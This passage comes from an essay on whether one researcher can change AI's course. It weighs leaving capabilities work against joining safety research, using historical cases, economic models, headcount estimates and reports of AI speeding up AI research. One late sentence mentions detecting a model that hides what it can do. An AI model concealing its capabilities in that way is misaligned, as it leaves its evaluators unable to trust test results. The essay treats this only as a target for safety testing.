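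If others would eventually make the same discovery, a researcher who withholds it only delays it. But lists of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common such cases are, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that did count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians and scientists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk was about 2.5% per project. A later study of structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every new protein structure in a shared database before publication, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For US patents the figure was only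 about 0.02%, judging by the number of official disputes over who had invented something first.

Important discoveries attract more competition than ordinary ones. The most popular group of proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and structures that several teams had solved later received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. Based on the review, somebody else has perhaps a 10% chance each year of making a given important discovery, compared with 2 to 3% for an ordinary one. The table converts such rates into waiting times, assuming the chance stays the same each year. The 50% figure is invented to represent a crowded field in which everyone knows what they are looking for.

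| Annual chance that someone else finds it | Still unfound after 2 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 25% | almost 0% | 1 year |

Wars provide another check on whether discoveries are inevitable, since they cut scientists off from one another. After the First World War began, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' published topics diverged more each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans hardly touched. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, and found that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. If discoveries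 were as inevitable as the lists suggest, the two sides should have found much the same things. But it isn't clear that either side missed many of the most important results.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, qualified his own claim. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem to avoid what they regard as wasteful duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of less talented people to do so.

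A researcher is more likely to alter a technology's path when few others are looking for the same thing. Every AI company wants cheaper training, so if one researcher didn't look for a way to cut its cost, or found one and withheld it, someone else would probably find it soon. By contrast, only a handful of people may be looking for a new way to test for dangerous behaviour. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the ideas most at risk of going unfound are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them in advance. Some safety research is of this kind. However, estimates of how often others would make the same discovery come mostly from academic science, and nobody has measured this for AI safety.

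Multiple discovery therefore weakens the case for avoiding popular research much more than it weakens the case for joining neglected research. Merton's point about duplication even suggests that two people working on the same difficult safety problem may not be wasting their time, because one of them may fail, or may publish a solution that nobody notices until the other publishes it again, which he thought happened often.

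### What happens when a leading scientist dies

It is hard to tell what people contribute to a field from what happens after they change jobs, because they may leave when the field is declining or their own work is going badly. Premature deaths are less likely to coincide with these problems, so economists have used them as a natural experiment.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared them with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators were still alive. After a death, the collaborators' published output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. According to MIT News, the effect appeared only after several years. It was strongest among people who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's own. Recent collaborators were affected only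 slightly more than others, so losing help on joint projects was not the main cause. Some of the dead scientists had good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, but losing those connections didn't help explain the decline either. The economists concluded that the collaborators had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

That looks like good evidence that individuals matter, but it covers only collaborators, and others in the field might do more when collaborators do less. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whole fields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. It used software to group papers by similarity of subject, which produced 3,076 small subfields in which the dead scientists had worked, averaging about 76 papers each, and 31,142 comparison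 subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

Relative to the comparison subfields, papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the smaller percentage rise outweighed the larger fall. Total output rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Within five years, the extra papers by others had made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

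The subfields recovered in size after their leaders died, but they changed direction. Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on other literature and seldom built on its former leader's work. Their papers were also unusually influential, and the number that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the leading scientist was alive. The scientists' eminence explains this better than their formal power, since only three of the 452 scientists sat on NIH grant panels in their last five years, and only three others edited journals. When a scientist in the more cited half of the group died, outsiders' papers rose by about 13%. For the less cited half, the rise was about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

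The researcher with two job offers is unlikely to be holding a field back by her presence or supplying ideas to dozens of collaborators. The scientists in the 2019 study came from roughly the top 5% of the profession, and those who died had won an average of $16.6 million in NIH grants. If fields can recover from losing people like that within five years, they can probably recover from losing an ordinary researcher too. But this is an extrapolation, and neither study tracked whether employers filled vacant posts or how good the replacements were. Both counted papers and citations, which are poor measures of how fast a dangerous capability advances.

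Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their 2019 results to fields in which a few large teams need very expensive equipment, such as particle physics. Building the largest AI models is more like particle physics in this respect than like running a biology laboratory. A newcomer with a fresh idea can't easily enter the field when an experiment costs many millions of dollars, but a company that already owns the computers has a strong reason to hire someone else to use them.

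The studies give more support for joining a field than for leaving one. If collaborators lose 5 to 8% of their output when an excellent scientist dies, she presumably raised their output by a similar amount while she was alive. A scientist that good who moved into safety research might raise her new colleagues' output and add her own, though she might also discourage newcomers with different ideas if she became eminent enough.

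### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, the physicist who wanted to take precautions against Fermi's 10%, also tried to slow nuclear research by persuading physicists not to publish. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). When a uranium nucleus splits, it can release neutrons that split other nuclei. If each split releases enough neutrons, a chain reaction is possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February 1939, before anyone had measured how many neutrons each split releases, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to keep such results out of the journals because he feared Germany would use them.

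Joliot's team published in March that splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard and Fermi, at Columbia University, had similar results. They sent their papers to a journal but asked it to hold them back. In April Joliot refused to join the agreement to withhold results, partly because some of the information was already public. His team then published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive. The Columbia physicists gave up and let their papers appear.

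This is what one would expect if the argument from weakness is right. Several laboratories could make the measurement, so one refusal to stay silent was enough to make everyone else's silence pointless. It is also an example of the unilateralist's curse, since Joliot was the person with the most favorable view of publishing.

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite is cheap, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many. Fermi's group measured the absorption and found that graphite would work if it was pure enough. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, because he thought secrecy in science was absurd, but their colleague George Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way.

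Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made his own measurement and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project depended on heavy water instead, which came from a single plant in Norway that saboteurs attacked in 1943. In December 1942 Fermi's team ran the world's first reactor, which used graphite. In the version of the story most favorable to Szilard, Germany lost its chance of a working reactor because one measurement was withheld.

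The historian Mark Walker disputes this. In his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and army officials knew that purer graphite might work but preferred heavy water because purifying enough graphite looked too expensive. German officials had also concluded by 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they gave the project far fewer resources than the Americans gave theirs. Secrecy may have contributed to Germany's failure to build a reactor, but it is much harder to show that secrecy prevented a German bomb.

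Even so, Szilard's persistence kept an important result secret for years. He had tried and failed to do this in 1939, but in 1940 only one group had the figure, and the people he had to persuade worked down the corridor. Withholding also had a drawback he didn't foresee. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

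### Rotblat's departure

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He arrived at its Los Alamos laboratory early in 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, decided that he no longer had a reason to be there, and left at Christmas. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that officials let him go on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons with his colleagues and instead said he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

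The project tested its first bomb less than seven months later, and nobody has found any sign that Rotblat's absence delayed it. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and the remaining physicists could share out his work. Because he stayed silent, he also lost the chance to persuade others to follow him. He later said that some colleagues had shared his doubts but stayed for fear of damaging their careers. They might have listened to him.

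Rotblat's departure did nothing to stop a very large project that was nearly finished and had the full support of a government at war. His case is sometimes used as proof that conscientious departures are useless, but a senior scientist who left a small project at the start, or fifty people who left together and said why, would be in a different position.

Rotblat's story also complicates the claim that rivals in a race carry on regardless of what others do. The American project began as a race against Germany, but by the time he left, Germany had effectively stopped and the Americans carried on. The Soviet programme was fairly small until the United States used the bomb in August 1945, when Stalin made it an urgent priority. Rivals respond to what they see the leader achieve, so slowing the leader can sometimes slow the followers too, but only if they notice. A competitor might react to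 news that a leading company had halted a project, but it probably wouldn't react to news that the company had one fewer researcher.

After the war Rotblat turned to medical physics and the effects of radiation. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private. The conferences are often credited with helping to prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. It is uncertain how much credit they or Rotblat deserve, but he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The possible effects of his work with Pugwash are easier to identify than those of his decision to leave the Manhattan Project.

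### When early choices last

Economists who study the direction of innovation ask why some technologies get much more research than others. Their work helps explain when a small push has a lasting effect and when the market cancels it.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing designs for the same general technology. A fixed number of scientists choose which design to work on. A design is more likely to improve if more scientists work on it, though each one adds less than the last. Those who succeed share the income from selling the improvement. At first the designs are equally good, so half the scientists work on each. If only one design then improves, scientists working on it in the next round can expect to earn more, because it sells well whether or not the other catches up, while the lagging design can at best match it.

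According to the paper's formulas, if the scientists stayed evenly split and each design had a 50% chance of improving, a scientist on the leading design would expect to earn 2.2 times as much as one on the lagging design. Scientists therefore move to the leader until crowding evens out the returns. Even with no switching costs for scientists or customers, a lucky early success in the model is enough to draw most of the research to one design.

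Gans uses nuclear reactors as a historical example. After the Second World War, engineers could have built civilian power stations around heavy water or ordinary ("light") water. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer. But the US Navy chose light water for its submarines, private companies built on that experience, and light-water reactors improved while the alternatives fell behind, except in Canada, which stayed with heavy water. Similarly, electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. Drivers began to switch back in large numbers only recently, although people had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more.

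The same incentives can also undo one person's choice. Suppose a few scientists in the model leave the leading design on principle and join the lagging one. The lagging design is now more crowded, so each scientist there earns less, while those still on the leading design earn more. Some of the scientists who care only about income then move the opposite way, until each design has as many scientists as before. The principled scientists have changed who works on each design but not how much work gets done on it. This offsetting stops only when nobody else is willing to move, or when the people who left could do something the others can't.

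An individual's choice is therefore most likely to have a lasting effect if she makes it before one approach has taken the lead, and if her contribution could decide which one does. The researcher doesn't have that opportunity at the company. It is already training large models, its competitors are doing much the same, and all of them want cheaper training.

People can also change a technology's direction later by changing which products are profitable. The chemist Thomas Midgley was responsible for both leaded petrol and freon, a refrigerant whose relatives damaged the ozone layer. When governments restricted these products, companies switched to safer alternatives that were more expensive at the time, and regulation encouraged research to improve them. Someone who helps write a good rule of this kind can redirect many researchers, and others won't replace them in the old work because it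 is no longer as profitable. Gans finds that making developers pay for the harm they cause usually works better than banning a line of research in advance, since nobody knows at the outset which design is harmful.

He also gives a reason to be careful about supporting the lagging design. If both designs might turn out to be harmful, society can insure itself by keeping the lagging one alive, or by putting more effort into the leader until its benefits are large enough to outweigh any harm. An AI company might use this argument to justify capabilities work, but it relies on the basic version of the model, in which the harm doesn't grow as the technology improves. Safety researchers worry that the harm from AI might grow as it improves.

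### What this means for leaving and for joining

A researcher who declines capabilities work in the hope of slowing AI faces all four parts of the argument from weakness. The completion conjecture is the least serious, because it allows for delay and a delay may satisfy her. Multiple discovery is more serious if she would be working on something that every company wants. So is competition, since her employer's rivals would have no reason to slow down. But the refilling of her post is usually enough by itself to cancel most of her effect. If the company hires someone nearly as good next month, her decision barely affects AI development, and the other obstacles reduce that effect further. Exceptions are possible for people with very rare skills, people who can take others with them, and projects so new that a few people can determine their course.

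She may still have good reasons to decline, such as not wanting to take part in something she believes is wrong. Those reasons don't depend on slowing the company down, so her inability to do so doesn't weaken them.

Most of the argument is much weaker when applied to safety work. Somebody may eventually invent every useful safety method, but a method that arrives after the disaster it could have prevented is of no use, whereas a capability that arrives two years late is still dangerous. So "someone will do it in the end" is a fair reply to a person who hopes to prevent a technology for good, but a poor one to a person trying to have a safeguard ready in time.

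Competition between companies doesn't cancel the effect of safety work the way it cancels the effect of refusing to do capabilities work. If the nonprofit publishes a better test for dangerous behaviour, a rival company can't undo that by working faster, and may adopt the test itself. Competition can still reduce the benefit, because a company in a hurry is likely to ignore a safeguard that makes its models slower or more expensive. The researcher therefore has some reason to prefer methods that add little delay or expense.

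The part of the argument about replacement applies to both offers, since the nonprofit may also have another good applicant. The donor's grant, however, could create a post that would otherwise not exist, unless another donor was about to fund it.

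## Working out what one person's move adds

If the researcher takes the nonprofit's job, the safety field gains less than one researcher and the AI industry loses less than one, after allowing for replacement. The safety field is far smaller, so its gain is proportionally much larger than the industry's loss. A simple model, invented here for illustration, gives a rough idea of how much larger.

Suppose *S* people do safety work and *C* people do capabilities work, and AI becomes dangerous after *K* researcher-years of capabilities work. *C* people take *K*/*C* years to get there. In that time, *S* people complete *K* × *S*/*C* researcher-years of safety work. If the ratio *S*/*C* rises by 1%, the world gets 1% more safety research before it needs it. When one person chooses safety work over capabilities work, the ratio changes by about

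**(1 − *q*)/*S* + (1 − *r*)/*C* − *s*/*C***

Here *q* is the chance that someone equally good would have filled the safety post anyway, and *r* is the share of her capabilities work that a replacement does. The spillover, *s*, is the extra capabilities progress that results from her joining the safety field. Its unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount an average capabilities researcher would produce in the same time.

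If there are 1,000 safety workers and 50,000 capabilities workers, with *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, she raises the ratio by 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.05%, by joining. She raises it by only 0.1 ÷ 50,000, or 0.0002%, by staying out of capabilities work, so joining has 250 times the effect. Net spillover would have to exceed about 25 researcher-equivalents to cancel the benefit. Her own project could produce about twice that before the benefit was cancelled, if the person who would otherwise have had her post would have caused the same spillover.

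We can also express the gain from leaving as a delay. If AI progress is proportional to labour, losing a tenth of one researcher out of 50,000 slows it by two parts in a million. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so each year she stays out of capabilities work delays AI by about one minute. If the company never replaced her, the delay would be about ten minutes a year.

### Counting the researchers

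In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations concerned with AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. These figures come from a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The list's compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

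The list undercounts some organisations and overcounts others. It gives one university centre 10 technical safety staff, but a researcher there put the true number at 18. It gives another centre 25, but someone there guessed that only a quarter of them did relevant work. The list also omits many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. If that continued and the number of policy staff grew more slowly, the total for 2026 would be around 1,300.

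Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a higher figure of 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers for 2025. Its breakdown of 150 to 300 senior, 500 to 1,000 mid-career and 1,000 to 2,000 junior researchers adds up to slightly less than that. The figure excludes another 2,000 to 5,000 people in machine learning whose work is relevant to safety. An automated check by Longterm Wiki found only partial support for the figure, because the underlying source counts everyone working on major AI risks, and not all of them work on the danger of AI seeking power.

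Capabilities workers are harder to count. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that existing measures of the AI workforce lump together many roles that need different skills, so it tries to isolate the American jobs that involve developing AI. *Leading AI companies*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks staff at the leading companies. Neither approach gives quite the number required for the model, because many AI developers never work on the most capable AI systems, and AI companies also employ lawyers and salespeople. The table therefore uses assumed values of *C* from 5,000 to 200,000 and keeps *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.9.

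| Safety workers | Capabilities workers | Gain from joining | Gain from leaving | Joining ÷ leaving | Spillover that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (round number) | 50,000 | 0.050% | 0.0002% | 250 | 25 |
| 1,100 (2025 count) | 50,000 | 0.045% | 0.0002% | 227 | 23 |
| 1,300 (2026 extrapolation) | 50,000 | 0.038% | 0.0002% | 192 | 19 |
| 3,500 (high estimate) | 50,000 | 0.014% | 0.0002% | 71 | 7 |
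| 1,100 | 200,000 | 0.045% | 0.00005% | 909 | 91 |
| 1,100 | 5,000 | 0.045% | 0.002% | 23 | 2.4 |
| 3,500 | 5,000 | 0.014% | 0.002% | 7 | 0.8 |

The gain from joining doesn't depend on the number of capabilities workers, so uncertainty about that number has little effect on the main result, but it matters a great deal for spillover. With 200,000 capabilities workers, a safety project could accidentally do the work of 90 of them and still help on balance. In the bottom row, doing the work of less than one is enough to make the project harmful. That row is probably too pessimistic, because it combines a broad definition of safety work with a narrow definition of capabilities work, but it shows that the comfortable margin of 25 depends on a guess.

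Replacement also matters, because the gain from joining divided by the gain from leaving is *C*/*S* × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*). Suppose a researcher has a rare skill and the company could replace only half of what she does, so *r* is 0.5, while the safety post has so many good applicants that *q* is 0.9. With the numbers in the bottom row, leaving would do 3.5 times as much as joining. With 1,100 safety workers and 50,000 capabilities workers, joining would still do about nine times as much as leaving.

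### From a ratio to a risk

A rise of 0.045% is hard to interpret without some idea of what safety research achieves. In the earlier example, 20 years of research halves a 10% risk from AI, an average cut of 0.25 percentage points a year. If the 1,100 people in the 2025 count are making progress at that rate, the 0.045% that the researcher adds lowers the risk by about 1.1 in a million for each year she works. Across 8 billion people, that is about 9,000 expected lives saved per year of her work.

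The result is large because there are so many people, even though the chance that ten years of her work had prevented a catastrophe would be only about 1 in 90,000. If the field needed 100 years to halve the risk, the figure of 9,000 would fall to about 1,800.

On the same assumptions, a one-minute delay to AI gives the safety field an extra minute of research, which is worth about 40 lives. If superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, as in the earlier calculation, the same delay also means about 118 more deaths. So the value of leaving could be negative as well as small.

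### Why headcounts mislead

The model treats each person as an average member of the field, but the 1,101st safety researcher may be worth less than the average of the first 1,100. The best projects probably already have people working on them, and experienced researchers have limited time to supervise newcomers. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

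**labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45**

With this formula, 1% more labour produces only about 0.55% more progress if computing power stays the same, so the one-minute delay shrinks to about 35 seconds. If the formula also holds for safety research, the gain from joining falls from 0.045% to 0.025%, and the comparison between joining and leaving doesn't change. Safety research, especially theoretical research, probably depends less on computing power than the formula assumes, so the gain would fall by less.

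Returns may also rise before they diminish. If safety is all or nothing and the problem is very hard, a field that has barely started gains almost nothing from another year's work, because it will fail either way. A field that is nearly certain to succeed doesn't gain much either, so extra work is most valuable when success is in doubt. Someone who thinks the field is hopelessly far behind therefore has less reason to join it than its small size suggests, unless partial safety would still reduce the harm.

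People's contributions also vary widely. Suppose a tenth of safety researchers produce half of the field's progress. Each of them then contributes five times the average, and everyone else contributes 0.56 times as much as the average. With *q* at 0.5, a typical newcomer would raise the ratio by about 0.025% and an exceptional one by 0.23%. These proportions are invented, but they show that most people can add much less than the average.

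A newcomer might also be much better at her old job than at her new one. If she were five times as productive as the average capabilities worker but only half as productive as the average safety researcher, joining safety work would still do 23 times as much as leaving capabilities work, down from 227 times. The model's conclusion therefore holds even with quite large errors about how good she would be.

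### Shares or absolute numbers

Using the ratio assumes that safety and capabilities matter only relative to each other. Tomasik asks whether outcomes depend on the fractions of people on each side or on their absolute numbers. In an election, the fractions decide the outcome. His contrasting example is shelters that would let civilisation recover from a near-extinction. Many altruists want them because they hope humanity will colonise space. Tomasik, who prioritises reducing suffering, probably opposes them because they make colonisation more likely without making people's values more humane.

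Suppose the amount of work on shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. If education turns 10 supporters and 1 opponent into 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, the ratio stays the same, but net support grows from 9 to 900.

A training programme for AI researchers could have a similar effect. Suppose it produces 10 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. With 1,100 people in safety and 50,000 in capabilities, the programme raises safety labour by 0.9% and capabilities labour by 0.2%. The ratio of safety to capabilities labour rises by about 0.7%. But if AI was 20 years away and progress is proportional to labour, it now arrives about two weeks sooner. Whether the programme helped depends on whether safety needs the extra researchers more than the lost time.

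Sometimes the number of capabilities workers also hardly matters. If the supply of computer chips determines when powerful AI arrives, a researcher who leaves a company doesn't delay it, and spillover from safety work doesn't bring it much closer, so only the number of safety researchers counts. But in a political fight over a new rule, the difference between the two sides may decide the outcome, as in Tomasik's example. Before counting replacement, a person who leaves the larger side then matters as much as one who joins the smaller side. With the same replacement figures, joining would do only five times as much as leaving, because the relative sizes of the two sides would no longer matter.

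### Research that has to happen in order

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, think that having more time matters more than having more people. They argue that part of the work has to happen in sequence because each step needs concepts from the one before. Einstein spent years developing general relativity, and hiring more physicists might not have produced it any faster. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone sees how to replace it.

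Their argument uses a toy example in which aligning an AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four lines of research, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it. If powerful AI is 26 years away, all four lines can finish in time. If AI arrives two years sooner, none of them can, even if the work that sped up its arrival also completed the other 900 researcher-years.

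In this example *S*/*C* is the wrong measure. Doubling both safety and capabilities labour leaves the ratio unchanged but halves the time available to 13 years, when each line of research is only about half finished. A person who joins the work that many can do at once adds nothing, because that work would have been finished in time anyway. In the formula, her gain from joining falls to zero, and only the small gain from leaving remains to offset spillover. The spillover needed to cancel the benefit falls from about 25 researcher-equivalents to 0.1, so a safety project that advances AI even slightly would do harm.

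The researcher would do much more good by starting one of the four slow lines earlier. A year's head start gives that line as much extra time as delaying AI by a year. If each person-year of abstaining from capabilities work delays AI by one minute, a one-year delay would take about 500,000 person-years. But a head start helps only if no other essential line finishes too late.

One reply to this argument is that nearly everything researchers do affects when AI arrives, so the size of the effect matters. An alignment researcher who took this view suspected that persuading someone to start useful safety work would achieve far more than persuading someone to stop this kind of capabilities work. That fits the model's result. Another reply is that capabilities research may have bottlenecks of its own, and AI won't arrive sooner if spillover from safety research speeds up only the other steps.

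A deeper disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. Engineering work can usually be divided among many people, and countries have sped it up greatly in wartime by assigning more people to it. If imperfect methods are enough to control each generation of AI, and each generation can help researchers prepare for the next, nobody has to spend 25 years finishing a theory first. The pessimists answer that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve.

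The toy example shows that bringing AI forward could be disastrous, but not that it probably would be, since its outcome depends on 25 years being just short of 26. It also gives one person less guidance than it might seem to. If powerful AI is 5 to 20 years away, as Bengio estimated in 2023, any line of research that needs 25 years will finish too late unless AI speeds it up or governments slow AI down. A researcher can't cause a delay that long by changing jobs, but she could work on policies that might, or on research that can be finished in time.

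### When AI does much of the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. In 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the work at Anthropic. It examined data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speedup.

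Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

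If progress has doubled, researchers must be doing much more than twice as much work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.

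Cotra thinks the figure by late 2026 may be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Such reports can be too high, because people also use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, in which case AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. Under his formula, a company that wants to find methods at 2.5 times the rate needs about 5.3 times as much labour if its computing power for experiments stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much of each if the two grow together. The estimate of ten is therefore much less certain than the evidence that progress has sped up.

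AI's effect on one person's share of safety work depends on whether it makes people more productive or does the work itself. If AI makes every safety researcher, including a newcomer, three times as productive, she still adds one part in 1,100, before allowing for the chance that someone else would have taken the job. But if AI systems do the work of 9,900 safety researchers by themselves, the field has the equivalent of 11,000 people and her share falls to a tenth of what it was.

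In late 2026 AI still seemed mainly to multiply people's work. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it could soon do so, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

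AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. One forecast scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up. Capabilities averaged 6.45 and safety 5.21, mainly because capabilities researchers get better feedback. A researcher who makes training cheaper can measure the saving, but one working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea works. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, while making AI more efficient to train and use scored second highest, at 7.09.

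The forecaster spent about a week on the scores, averaged them with ratings from three chatbots and warned readers to take them lightly. A critic pointed out that the order could reverse. As AI systems take on tasks that last weeks, testing whether a new one is more capable will also take weeks, while many safety experiments will stay short. The critic made an exception for efficiency work, where researchers can keep the AI model the same and measure only the cost. The company is offering the researcher this kind of work. If AI can soon do much of it, her refusal will delay AI by even less than the model's estimate.

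If AI helps capabilities work more than safety work, the effect could be far larger than that of any career choice. Suppose AI multiplies capabilities labour by ten and safety labour by three. The ratio of safety to capabilities labour then falls by 70%, while one person's move raises it by 0.045%. Someone who raised the safety multiplier by 1%, from 3 to 3.03, would improve the ratio as much as 22 people making that move. They could do this by turning a vague safety problem into one with a measurable result, writing research plans that AI systems can carry out, or helping safety organisations adopt new tools. Some of this would also help capabilities researchers.

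Faster research also changes the value of starting early. If total safety labour, including AI's, doubles every year for five years, the first year supplies only about 3% of the total. Routine work done now may then matter very little, because AI could repeat it with little effort in 2030. Work that later researchers need before they can start matters more, because delaying it delays everything that depends on it. AI could also help with slow theoretical work. Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which helps sequential work more than ten extra colleagues would. In the forecast, however, AI helps least with alignment theory.

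So what the tester does matters more than her job title. According to the forecast, testing for dangerous capabilities is the safety work that AI can speed up most easily. If she spent years running tests by hand, AI would probably take over much of the job. She would add more by working out what to test for and how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, since AI systems could then run the tests she designed.

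She also has less time to prepare. If powerful AI was ten years away at the old pace, it is five years away at double that pace, and two years of retraining would take up 40% of the remaining time instead of 20%. If she worked at the company for three years to save money before moving to safety, AI would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in six years at the old pace.

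## Specialisation: who should do which work

The calculations so far suggest that safety work could use another person, but not that this researcher should be the one to do it. People often address that question with the argument from specialisation, which combines three claims: expertise takes a long time to acquire, people differ in what they do well, and very few people work on AI safety. These claims need different evidence and don't always favour the same choice.

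### Three claims about specialising

Suppose it takes two years of full-time study to become useful in AI safety. Someone who spends a 40-year career on it can then do 38 years of useful work. Ten people who each spend four years on it also put in 40 years, but they spend 20 of those learning. Half a day a week each is worse, because the two years of study would then take 20, and powerful AI may well arrive before they finish.

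People also improve with practice. CORE Econ's *Specialization, comparative advantage, and markets* gives the example of Ford, which built 3,791 of one model of armoured truck during the Second World War. The hours of work per truck fell by half as the staff learned. Research is less repetitive than building trucks, so practice may help researchers less, but it very likely still helps.

This is a good reason for some people to specialise in safety, but it doesn't show who should. It is an equally good reason for someone else to spend a career making training cheaper.

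Comparative advantage helps decide who should do which work, but the answer depends on which skills are scarce. In Melchin's *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an experienced campaigner against factory farming who also has a biology degree should develop meat substitutes and leave the campaigning to a less experienced activist with a history degree. But if the world had plenty of good biologists and hardly any activists, she should campaign instead.

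The claim that safety work is neglected starts from people's motives. Companies pay well for capabilities work, and people who aren't worried about AI are happy to do it, while safety work depends much more on the few who are worried. Suppose 5 of 100 AI researchers are worried and all five work on safety. If two of them move to capabilities because they are slightly better at it, the number of people working on capabilities rises by about 2%, but the number working on safety falls by 40%. A worried researcher should therefore compare her skills mainly with those of others who might do safety work, since the other 95 won't apply for safety jobs.

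A researcher who is brilliant at cutting training costs and merely good at testing may be better suited to the company, even though the nonprofit's work is more neglected. The online essay *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* suggests a way to weigh both considerations. It treats comparative advantage as a rule for using resources well, which would apply even to a dictator assigning every worker on an island that trades with nobody. A commenter objected that the idea gives very weak career advice once there are more than two kinds of work. The reply suggested valuing one more unit of each kind, then choosing the work with the highest total value.

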